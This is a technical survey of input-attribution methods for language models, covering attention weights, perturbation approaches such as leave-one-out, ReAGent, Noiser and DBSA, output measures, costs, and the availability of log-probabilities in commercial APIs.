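# Estimating which words a language model relies on by perturbing its input, and the problem of too many combinations

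## What it means for a language model to attend to a word

Input attribution estimates how much each part of a prompt contributed to a language model's response. People use it to find the passage behind a claim in a summary, to look for bias, and to check whether a model's explanation of its reasoning matches what it did. Perturbation methods do this by changing or deleting some words of the prompt, running the model again, and measuring how much the output changes. People often use the verb "attend" for two different things, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what a language model computes.

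A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. One common scheme splits "separate" into "separ" and "ate". Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, $p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$. A program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply $Y = y_1, \dots, y_m$ to a prompt $X$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Much of attribution involves measuring how this probability changes when the prompt changes.

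Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector of numbers for each token position and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention is the step inside a layer that carries information from one position to another, and several attention heads perform it side by side in each layer. In the notation of Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, slightly simplified, a head computes for position $i$

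$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, u_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{w \le i} \exp(s_{iw})}.$$

Here $u_j$ is the value vector, the content that position $j$ supplies, and $s_{ij}$ is a score that the head computes from the vectors at the two positions. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ for position $i$ are positive and add up to 1. The condition $j \le i$ means information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

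"The model attends to this word" may mean that some head gives the word's position a large attention weight $\alpha$. It may also mean that the output would be different without the word. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) define influence in the second sense in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, where a set of tokens influences a model if removing them would substantially affect what it generates.

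### Why a large weight need not mean a large effect

One reason is that the formula multiplies each weight by a value vector, and if that vector is close to zero, so is the product. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt almost 80 percent of the attention in Llama 405B falls on the first token, usually a special marker for the beginning of the text. They also examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that becomes active after an apostrophe. The rest of the time it puts its weight on the start marker, whose value vector is the smallest, and so adds next to nothing. The marker still matters because it limits how much information mixes between tokens. When they deleted it, swapping "greatest" for "best" elsewhere in the prompt changed the model's internal vectors much more. But people who ask which words a model relied on rarely have this kind of effect in mind.

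There is also no agreed way to combine a model's attention weights into one number. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small model by present standards, has 28 layers of 24 heads, and so 672 attention weights for every pair of positions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked the model Phi-3.5-mini for the shortest field goal in a football report. One head in layer 19 gave large weights to the three distances 27, 21 and 25, while two other heads gave large weights to unrelated parts of the text. The average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token. Averaging works tolerably for some models, and learning a coefficient for each head works better.

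A more serious problem is that the layers mix information between positions. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "goal" contains information from the words before it, so a large weight on that position in layer 20 may pass on information that came from "shortest". Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a university course page on attribution, gives this as the reason raw weights cannot trace information from input to output. Attention rollout tries to account for the mixing by multiplying the weight matrices through the layers. It agrees better with the effects of deleting words than raw weights do, but it treats the mixing as linear, while a transformer's layers are nonlinear.

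### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers debated whether attention weights explain predictions before transformers became the standard architecture. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. They tested both claims mainly on BiLSTMs (recurrent networks that read a text in both directions) with a single attention layer on top. For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight and by leave-one-out effect, which is the change in output when only that word is deleted. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets and classes.

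To test the other claim, they held the rest of the network fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the prediction nearly unchanged. They usually found some. In one hostile film review, the original weights were largest on "waste" and the substitute weights were largest on "was", but the network's output was 0.01 both times.

A control in the same paper suggests that mixing information between words weakens the correlation between attention and gradients, which measure how steeply the output responds to a small change in a word's vector. When Jain and Wallace used encoders that process each word separately before the attention step, the average correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.84, compared with 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM.

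Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, criticized the search for substitute attention weights. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so substituting other weights text by text degrades the model and proves little about it. They added that attention can provide one explanation without being the only one. When they trained whole networks adversarially, to make the same predictions with different attention, the weights could not differ from the originals as much as substitutes found text by text. They also used the weights in a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes, that network reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.503 with the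 adversarial weights. The original weights evidently carry some information about which words are useful.

Wiegreffe and Pinter, though, called the correlation experiments convincing and did not contest them. That concession mostly settles the question for anyone who wants to know a word's effect on the output. Later authors have objected, fairly as a general point, that agreement between explanation methods is a poor test when nobody knows the right answer. But leave-one-out directly measures what happens when a word is removed, and attention weights predicted it badly.

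*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) pointed out that most of the dispute concerned those simple BiLSTM classifiers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) later tested four generative transformers of up to 3.2 billion parameters, adding a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. Attention to those tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent, but predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, gains and losses cancelled in OPT-1.3B, and LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to get worse. Yet prepositions mattered in OPT-1.3B, where replacing them did more damage than replacing random content words at 16 of the 21 distances tested. The evidence is thin in places. The LLaMA runs used two random seeds, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention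 only at a distance of five tokens but report the null results at 40 to 90.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases in which a model followed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases in which it failed to. The average attention weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both, and the average on the forbidden word was 0.012 in the successes and 0.011 in the failures.

What the dispute lacked was a derivation. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, supplied one for a text classifier with a single attention layer. With one head, its output is $f = \sum_t \alpha_t\, (\ell \cdot u_t)$, where $\ell$ is the final linear layer. The gradient with respect to the vector $e_t$ that represents token $t$ is

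$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \left[ W_v^\top \ell + \frac{\ell \cdot (u_t - \bar u)}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_k^\top q \right],$$

where $\bar u$ is the attention-weighted average of the value vectors, $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, $q$ is the query vector and $d$ its length. For perturbation they took LIME, which deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the outputs. With many samples and a long text, its score for word $t$ approaches

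$$\tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t\, \ell \cdot u_t - \alpha_{h,t}\, \ell \cdot u_{h,t}\right),$$

where $h$ marks the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's place. Apart from the constant, this is what the word contributes minus what the placeholder would contribute at the same position.

Both expressions contain $\alpha_t$, which explains why attention correlates with the other methods, but they also contain $\ell$, which attention weights leave out. If $\ell \cdot u_t = 0$, the final layer cancels the word, whatever its attention weight. If the product is negative, the word pushes the prediction down, which an always-positive weight cannot represent. The proof covers one layer without further non-linearities and assumes that no word occurs twice, so it does not carry over to a full language model. It does show that attention differs from the other methods even in this simplest case, before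 any mixing between layers.

### What each method needs from the model

Attention-based methods need the attention weights inside every layer. Gradient methods need the model's parameters and a backward pass through the network, which takes more computation and memory than running the model. Perturbation methods need only the model's output for a given text, but they require many runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that perturbation took at least 32 runs per example to match a method trained to use attention weights.

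Companies that sell access to a model through an interface generally expose neither its attention weights nor its gradients, which leaves perturbation as the available method. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) suggests that analysing an open model is a poor substitute for perturbing the closed one. It compared pairs of models on yes-or-no questions and found that they agreed more about the answers than about which parts of the prompt the answers depended on. The median agreement on the effects of deleting a sentence was 0.451, and the best pair, two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, reached 0.826. For the deletion of single words, overall agreement fell to 0.168.

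### A comparison with programmers

*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares all three kinds of method. It uses "model attention" to mean the importance of a word to the output, whichever method computes it. Two programmers marked the words they considered essential in the descriptions of 1,138 short Python tasks, and a third checked a sample. The descriptions averaged 29.6 words, of which the programmers marked about seven. The models studied are now old. They were GPT-4 and five open models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters, and the best open model solved 23.7 percent of the tasks.

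Six of the twelve scoring methods summed attention weights, four used gradients and two used perturbation. BERT masking replaces one word at a time with a word guessed by BERT, a smaller language model, and measures how much the generated code changes. SHAP deletes many different sets of words and divides the credit among them using a rule from game theory. The table gives averages over the five open models for the 5, 10 or 20 highest-scoring tokens. F1 measures the overlap with the programmers' words, and Krippendorff's α measures agreement, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect. The gradient and attention rows use scores summed while the model wrote the code.

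| Method | F1, top 5 | F1, top 10 | F1, top 20 | α, top 5 | α, top 10 | α, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 45.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Input × gradient | 38.3% | 47.9% | 49.2% | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Attention, last layer | 30.9% | 47.2% | 51.4% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Attention, all layers | 33.2% | 46.4% | 51.0% | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

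Agreement was low throughout, and Kou and colleagues conclude that the models do not rely on the same words as programmers. They recommend BERT masking as the method that best matches the programmers' choices. It scores highest on F1 at every cut-off, but on α only for the top five tokens. Results from attention weights were erratic. Last-layer weights summed while the model processed the prompt gave the study's best match for CodeParrot (60.8 percent for the top ten) and one of its worst for GPT-J (7.8 percent for the top five). BERT masking stayed between 44 and 47 percent for the top five on all five open models. This consistency may be partly due to BERT itself. When BERT predicts the original word, as it often will for "the" or "of", the prompt does not change and the word scores zero for every model.

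The study also does not favour changing several words at once, since SHAP, which does so, scored well below BERT masking. But the two methods differ in other ways too, and SHAP had only 50 perturbed prompts per task. In a separate test, 22 students compared SHAP with a gradient method and an attention method on eight tasks, without BERT masking. They rated SHAP's match with their own attention highest, at 5.13 out of 7, against 4.59 and 3.62 for the other two. Neither result shows which method is right about the model, because a method may match a programmer's choice of words and still misidentify the words the model used. GPT-4, by far the strongest of the six models, matched the programmers worst under BERT masking.

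### Value function, attribution score and joint perturbation

Some notation lets us state the question without reference to people's expectations. Let $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ index the words that may be changed. For any subset $S$ of $N$, the value function $v(S)$ is the model's output, reduced to one number, when only the words in $S$ are kept. A common choice is the log-probability of the original reply $Y$, $v(S) = \log p(Y \mid X_S)$, where $X_S$ is the prompt without the other words. An attribution score $\phi_i$ is the number a method assigns to word $i$ to express its influence on that output. Leave-one-out sets $\phi_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. Joint perturbation changes two or more words in the same model call, so it measures $v$ on sets that are missing several words.

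Leave-one-out needs $n + 1$ model calls, including one for the full prompt, which is slow for a long document. It also misses combinations. If a prompt asks for French in two places, deleting either request leaves the reply in French, so both score near zero even though the language of the reply depends on them. Measuring every subset of words would catch this, but there are $2^n$ subsets, which is more than a billion for a 30-word task description. Joint perturbation methods measure a small selection of subsets and infer the values of the rest, which requires an assumption about the shape of $v$.

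## How a word is perturbed and how the change in output is measured

To define the value function $v(S)$, we must choose how to handle the positions of the missing words and how to express the change in the model's output as a number. Either choice can alter the scores enough to change which word ranks highest.

### Deleting or masking a word

The simplest perturbation is to delete the word and close the gap. This requires only the ability to send text to the model, and it shows what the model would have done if the user had left the word out. Captum, an open-source attribution library, does this by default when users mark out segments of a prompt. Its tutorial uses the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and measures how deleting parts of it changes the probability of a continuation about golf and hiking. Deleting "Dave" leaves the first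 sentence without a subject. Deletion also shifts every later word to an earlier position. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, warn that changes in length and position can affect the scores directly, and that this effect is hard to separate from the effect of the word itself.

Replacing a word with a placeholder keeps the other words in position. The placeholder can be a mask token, a token for unknown words, or a vector of zeros in place of the word's embedding (the vector that represents a token when it enters the model). Inserting a vector requires running the model oneself. Through a text interface, the model processes the placeholder as an ordinary string. BERT was trained with mask tokens, but most models that generate text were not.

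The choice of placeholder also affects a word's score in LIME, because Lopardo and colleagues' formula for it subtracts the placeholder's contribution from the word's. Amara and colleagues describe a related bias in which tests that blank out words favour those whose meaning is far from the placeholder's.

### The out-of-distribution problem

Language models are trained mostly on text without missing words. When a prompt is missing a word, the model may output a clarifying question, respond as if the gap were a typing error, or spread probability more evenly across possible continuations. The measured change then combines the loss of the word's information with the effect of the gap itself. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem, because the perturbed prompt is unlike the text the model was trained on.

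*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared four ways of removing important words from film reviews and news articles given to Gemma-it, a model trained to follow instructions: replacing them with substitutes written by an editor model, replacing them with placeholder tokens, erasing them, and hiding them from the attention step without altering the text. The editor model's texts stayed in distribution for Gemma-it, but the other three methods often produced inputs that were out of distribution, even when the words were only hidden from attention.

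Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed a remedy for models that classify text. Instead of leaving a gap, one averages the output over the words that might have stood there:

$$v(N \setminus \{i\}) \approx \sum_{w} q(w \mid X_{-i})\; f(X_{i \leftarrow w}),$$

where $X_{-i}$ is the prompt without word $i$, $X_{i \leftarrow w}$ is the prompt with $w$ in its place, $f$ is the model's output as a number, and $q$ is the probability of $w$ in that context. This is a reasonable definition of not knowing the word. But every candidate $w$ costs a model call, and $q$ has to come from some other model.

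Captum offers a version that takes less work, in which the user supplies the alternatives. Its tutorial replaces "Palm Coast" with "Seattle", so the score measures how the output differs between the two cities. Compared with Seattle, Palm Coast makes "playing golf" more likely and "hiking" less likely. The score might be different with Boston, so Captum can also sample replacements from a list and average the results. Some words have to change together, because "Seattle, FL" is as odd as a gap. The tutorial therefore groups the city with the state and the name with the pronoun.

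### Replacing a word with its nearest neighbour

A word can also be changed as little as possible. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, define sensitivity much like a derivative, as the change in the output distribution divided by the size of the change in the word, as that size approaches zero. Text can't be changed by infinitely small amounts, so they replace each word with one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space.

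Replacing a word with a synonym measures how much the output depends on the exact choice of word, not how much the model relies on the word. Changing "summarize" to "condense" in a request may have no effect, although the model would do something quite different if the verb were removed.

Finding a word's neighbours in the model's own embedding space requires access to the model's weights. Rauba and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 for synonyms, which they found better than those from word2vec, an older set of word vectors. They list "Accused", "Respondent" and "Litigant" for "Defendant", and a comma, an exclamation mark and an empty string for a full stop. Substituting the empty string deletes the full stop.

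The size of the perturbation also varies from word to word. Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, replaced tokens with their nearest neighbours in a BERT model trained to classify film reviews. Replacing rare words shifted the embedding further than replacing common ones, and the smallest shifts came mostly from punctuation and numbers. A rare word may therefore score high partly because its nearest neighbour is far away. Rauba and colleagues' definition would correct for this by dividing by the size of the perturbation, but their algorithm leaves out the division. Neighbours are also not always synonyms. In Conti and colleagues' model, the closest token to "ashamed" was "embarrassed" and the second closest was "proud".

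### Plausible substitutes from another model: ReAGent

*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) takes its substitute words from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. The substitutes usually fit the sentence, so the score reflects whether the model's prediction depends on the original word or would be about as likely with another plausible one. Besides RoBERTa, the method needs only the probability that the model under study gives to a chosen next token and a list of that model's most likely candidates.

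ReAGent is a joint perturbation method. It starts from random scores and repeats the same round many times. In each round it picks a random 30 percent of the tokens, replaces them all with RoBERTa's guesses, and measures the drop $\Delta p$ in the probability of the target token. It then updates the running total $s_i$ of every token:

$$s_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} s_i + \lambda & \text{if token } i \text{ was replaced} \\ s_i - \lambda & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \lambda = \log\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}.$$

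If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3, then $\Delta p = 0.5$ and $\lambda \approx 1.1$. The method adds $\lambda$ to the score of every replaced token, including those that did not contribute to the drop. Only repeating the process with other random sets of tokens can separate these from the tokens that did contribute. A softmax then turns the total scores into positive scores that add up to 1.

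Replacing several tokens at once lets ReAGent detect both requests in the prompt that asks for French twice, which leave-one-out misses. Suppose each request is one token and the target token becomes unlikely only when both are replaced. This happens in about 9 percent of rounds ($0.3 \times 0.3$), and each request gains $\lambda$ every time. A token with no effect gains $\lambda$ in 30 percent of those rounds and loses it in the other 70. On average, each request therefore gains $0.09\lambda$ per round, while an irrelevant token loses $0.036\lambda$. The two requests slowly rise to the top, but it is impossible to tell from the scores whether they are redundant or each matter on their own.

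The procedure stops if the target is still among the model's three most likely next tokens after the 70 percent of tokens with the lowest scores are replaced. The published algorithm runs this test before the first round, so it could return the random starting scores unchanged for a token that is easy to predict. For harder cases, the version in Inseq, an open-source attribution toolkit, allows up to 3,000 steps by default. The procedure runs separately for each token of the reply.

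As with BERT masking, the output doesn't change if the substitute is the same as the original word. Zhao and Shan report that substitutes from two sources other than RoBERTa performed poorly. With RoBERTa, they found ReAGent more faithful than seven other methods on six models of 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

### Bounded noise on the embedding: Noiser

In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) add random noise to word embeddings instead of changing the words themselves. They aim to keep the noise small enough that the model still makes its original prediction, which they expect to limit out-of-distribution effects. The score measures how much the model's confidence drops when noise is added to one word's embedding. The method needs write access to the embeddings, so it requires an open model.

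The method draws a noise vector $\mathbf{n}$ whose components follow a standard normal distribution. For each token $i$, a binary search finds the largest factor $k_i$ for which adding $k_i\mathbf{n}$ to that token's embedding leaves the predicted next token unchanged. The method then takes the smallest of these factors, $k_{\min}$, adds $k_{\min}\mathbf{n}$ to each token's embedding in turn, and records the fall in the probability of the original prediction. The search takes ten steps per token and the final stage uses ten noise vectors, so a 50-token prompt needs at least 1,000 runs of the model per predicted token.

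An embedding with added noise does not match any word in the vocabulary, so the model still receives an input that did not occur in training. An unchanged prediction shows that the disturbance was mild, but the input may still be abnormal. The binary search also assumes that once some amount of noise changes the prediction, more noise will not change it back.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues compared Noiser with nine other methods on six models of up to 9 billion parameters. Noiser had the highest faithfulness score for every model and task. The score is the logarithm of a method's advantage over random scores. When the models completed factual statements, Noiser averaged 1.81 and the next best method averaged 0.59. However, the faithfulness test may favour Noiser because it randomly blanks out parts of the embeddings, which resembles what Noiser does.

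Occlusion, which blanks out one token at a time, won a different test, in which Llama-3.3-70B had to guess the completion from only the highest-scoring half of the words. It guessed correctly in 51 percent of cases with the words chosen by occlusion and in 45 percent with those chosen by Noiser. Occlusion also needed the fewest words to preserve a correct guess. This is somewhat reassuring about the out-of-distribution problem, since the cruder perturbation was better at finding words that suffice for the answer.

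The search for $k_{\min}$ may not be worth the extra computation either. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also tried a fixed factor of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the embedding, which averaged 1.72 without any search. The fixed factor did better than $k_{\min}$ on both Gemma models, although they describe $k_{\min}$ as consistently best. Unscaled noise averaged 1.09.

### Tokens, words, phrases and sentences

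All these methods require deciding what counts as one unit. Tokens are often poor units for people. The tokenizer in Captum's example splits "Palm" into "Pal" and "m", and a separate score for "m" is of little use. Amara and colleagues give the example of "Himalayas" split into "Himal" and "ayas". They suggest averaging the scores of a word's tokens, or treating the tokens as a single unit from the start.

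These two options can give different results. If either half of a word is enough for the model to recognize it, replacing one half at a time has little effect, so the average of the two scores is also small. Replacing the whole word would reveal its effect. Results can also differ for phrases such as "Palm Coast", where removing one word leaves something that no longer names a city.

Larger units also mean fewer model calls. Grouping reduces Captum's biographical prompt to three units (name with pronoun, city with state, and occupation), so testing all $2^3 = 8$ combinations is easy. Another Captum example treats each of four sample film reviews, together with its correct label, as one unit. All four made the model less likely to label a new, favourable review as positive. Scores for single tokens would not show this effect, but scores for whole reviews cannot show which words in them were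 responsible.

### Turning the change in output into a number

The usual measure is the drop in the log-probability of a fixed reply $Y$, $\log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X')$, where $X'$ is the perturbed prompt. A negative value means that the word was making the reply less likely. Inseq's occlusion code discards the sign by taking the absolute value, so a word that makes the reply more likely and one that makes it less likely can get the same score.

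Once a long reply has begun in French, the next words will probably be French regardless of the prompt, because they also depend on the reply so far. The effect of an instruction about language therefore shows up mainly in the first few tokens.

Perplexity is the reply's log-probability on another scale, $\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{m}\log p(Y \mid X)\right)$ for a reply of $m$ tokens. With one fixed reply, it ranks the words exactly as log-probability does. But if the model writes a new reply to each perturbed prompt, the perplexity of that reply measures the model's confidence in it. A word whose deletion turns a confident yes into an equally confident no would then score zero.

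A divergence compares whole next-token distributions, so it also registers changes among tokens that are not in the original reply. One example is the Hellinger distance, which Ghasemi Madani and colleagues use in their faithfulness test:

$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_w \left(\sqrt{P(w)} - \sqrt{Q(w)}\right)^2}.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. Computing it requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so in practice it requires an open model.

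Finally, one can let the model answer freely, convert the answers into vectors with an embedding model, and compare the vectors. This method needs only the model's text output, and it can ignore differences in wording. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which have different probabilities but the same meaning. However, the result depends on the embedding model, which may miss a small difference that matters, such as a changed dose.

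An invented example shows how much the ranking of words can depend on the measure. A user asks, "Reply in formal English: is a soup made with vegetable stock strictly vegetarian?" The model can answer only "Yes", "Yeah" or "No", and its original answer is "Yes". The last column uses the energy distance, which measures how far apart two sets of answers are. The distance between "Yes" and "Yeah" is set to 0, and the distance between either of them and "No" is set to 1.

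| Word deleted | Yes | Yeah | No | Drop in log-probability of "Yes" | Hellinger distance | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| formal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | **0.56** | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| strictly | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.03 | **0.30** | 0.07 |
| vegetable | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.23 | **0.18** |

Each measure ranks a different word first. The log-probability of "Yes" depends most on "formal", because without it the model often outputs "Yeah". Deleting "strictly" gives the largest Hellinger distance, since it moves probability from "No" to "Yeah" while hardly changing the probability of "Yes". If only the meaning of the answer counts, "vegetable" comes first and "formal" has no effect. All three rankings are valid, because the first describes reliance for a particular wording, the second for the whole prediction, and the third for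 the meaning.

### Separating an effect from chance

Commercial models usually sample their tokens at random, so two answers to the same prompt differ. Comparing one answer from before a perturbation with one from after therefore cannot show whether the perturbed word caused the difference. Rauba and colleagues built Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA) to deal with this problem. It needs only sampled answers and an embedding model.

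For each word, DBSA draws $M$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_M$ to the original prompt and $M$ answers $y'_1, \dots, y'_M$ to the prompt with one neighbour substituted. It embeds all of them and compares them in pairs. Similarities among the original answers form the null distribution, which shows how much answers vary by chance. Similarities between original and perturbed answers form the alternative distribution. If the substitution has no effect, the two should look alike. To summarize the difference, DBSA computes the energy distance

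$$E = \frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{a,b} d(y_a, y'_b) - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{a,b} d(y_a, y_b) - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{a,b} d(y'_a, y'_b).$$

Rauba and colleagues describe $d$ as a similarity, but their code uses cosine distance, and the formula makes sense only with a distance. Cosine distance is 1 minus the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1. Substituting this into the formula and cancelling terms gives

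$$E = \lVert \bar{y} - \bar{y}' \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar{y}$ and $\bar{y}'$ are the average scaled embeddings of the two sets of answers. With cosine distance, then, the score depends only on how far the average answer moves. A substitution that made the answers much more varied around the same average would score zero. Rauba and colleagues wanted a distance that captures more than a shift in the average, and this combination does not provide one. The loss may be small in practice, since they found similar word rankings with two other distances, L1 and L2, that do not reduce to a difference of averages.

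$E$ is rarely exactly zero even when a word has no effect, because two random samples have slightly different averages. A permutation test estimates how large $E$ gets by chance. It pools the $2M$ answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recomputes $E$, 500 times in total. The p-value is the share of random splits with an $E$ at least as large as the observed one. DBSA then averages $E$ and the p-value over a word's neighbours and over all its occurrences.

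Averaging p-values is questionable because the average no longer has the usual meaning of a p-value. If one of three neighbours changes the answers drastically, with a p-value of 0.001, and the other two give 0.4, the average is 0.27 and the word appears to have no significant effect. In a clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words reached the 0.05 threshold. Rauba and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model was stable, but failing to detect an effect this way is weak evidence that there is none.

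DBSA can also underrate repeated words because it changes one occurrence at a time. In Rauba and colleagues' sample contract, "Company" occurs four times. Each substitution leaves three intact, so the word may score low even if the answers depend on it.

### What DBSA costs

The published code draws 40 answers per prompt, and the sample list of substitutes has three per word. For a 50-word prompt, DBSA then needs 40 answers to the original prompt and $50 \times 3 \times 40 = 6{,}000$ to perturbed prompts, or 6,040 in all. The algorithm as printed draws new answers to the original prompt for every substitute, which raises the total to 12,000. If the original answers are reused and the interface returns 40 answers per request, 151 requests are enough. The model still has to generate all 6,040 answers, which is about 1.5 million tokens if each reaches the 256-token maximum. Leave-one-out on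 the same prompt takes 51 calls if the log-probability of the reply is available.

### How well DBSA has been tested

Rauba and colleagues varied most of the settings. They compared the three distances between embeddings, and they also compared the energy distance with the earth mover's distance and a difference of means. These last three measures consistently ranked the same words as important. The correlation between the word rankings of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuated with few samples and stabilized as the number of samples grew.

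Rank correlations among seven different models were low, ranging from −0.07 to 0.44. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14, although Rauba and colleagues cite them as an example of higher agreement between related models. The highest correlation was between Mistral-7B and a model for writing image prompts. The models may depend on different words, but sampling noise would also lower the correlations, and measuring how much would require repeated runs on the same model.

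Rauba and colleagues do not compare DBSA with other methods on a benchmark. They argue that it addresses a new task without correct answers to compare against, and that existing methods need access to the model's internals or were designed for tasks with a fixed set of outputs. They present it as a tool for exploration. That explains why no existing benchmark fits, but DBSA could still be tested on the kind of prompts Amara and colleagues recommend building, in which the decisive words are known in advance.

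### Which commercial interfaces still return log-probabilities

Much of this work is estimating probabilities by sampling, which is unnecessary if the interface reports them. The evidence on which interfaces did so in 2026 comes mainly from developer forums, where users describe what their requests returned.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that requests for log-probabilities had suddenly begun to fail on the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. When J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, a reply on Google's forum said it was intended behaviour for all 3.X models. J_Kvt found that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities,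 but a user in the other thread said that 2.5 had stopped returning them too.

OpenAI's models differ in whether they return log-probabilities. The original GPT-5 series rejects requests for them with a message that reasoning models do not support them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread dated March 30, 2026 on OpenAI's forum, users obtained log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4. One user found that requests to the last three failed when they asked for two or more alternatives at each position, but another later got 20 from GPT-5.4. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who had set the reasoning effort to "none" received log-probabilities for ordinary text but an empty list for output in a fixed data format. These tests do not cover models after GPT-5.4, and this behaviour can change suddenly, so a trial request is the only safe check.

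An interface that returns log-probabilities only for the text the model has just written may not provide $\log p(Y \mid X')$, the log-probability of the original reply under a changed prompt. If the model writes a different reply to the changed prompt, the interface doesn't return the log-probability of the original one. For single-token replies, a list of alternative tokens with their log-probabilities can supply the value, provided the original token is on the list.

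Without log-probabilities, one has to estimate the probability of an answer by sampling the model repeatedly and counting. If a model answers yes half the time, the share of yes in 40 samples has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 11, so only large effects can be detected. Reducing the error of the difference to 2.5 points takes 800 answers per prompt. Counting doesn't work for a reply of several sentences, because the model may never write exactly the same text again. One then has to measure something coarser than the probability of the exact reply, such as its meaning.

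## Testing one word at a time, and testing every combination

The leave-one-out score of word $i$ is, as before, $\text{score}(i) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) call this method feature ablation in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*. By default, Captum uses the log-probability of a reply as $v$, and the user can supply the reply or let the model generate it.

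Miglani and colleagues warn that changing features one at a time may miss interactions between them. Grouping related words, as Captum's tutorial does, solves this only when someone can tell in advance which words belong together.

### What leave-one-out costs

Each of the $n + 1$ calls processes nearly the whole prompt, so the computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) estimates the total at $2PT\,n(n-1)$ arithmetic operations for a model with $P$ parameters and $n$ units of $T$ tokens each. To test each word in a 1,000-word prompt, the model processes about a million words.

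On an open model, about half of this work is unnecessary. Information flows only forwards through the text, so deleting word 40 doesn't change what the model computes for words 1 to 39. A program can store those results and recompute only what follows the deletion. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors. Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times, compared with the theoretical factor of two.

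They also computed the scores with smaller models from the same family. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require evidence from several Wikipedia articles, the sentence scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter version. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the correlation was 0.88. Both figures are much higher than the median agreement of 0.451 that *Surrogate Fidelity* found between pairs of models, but here the models came from the same family and scored the same reply, which the largest one had written.

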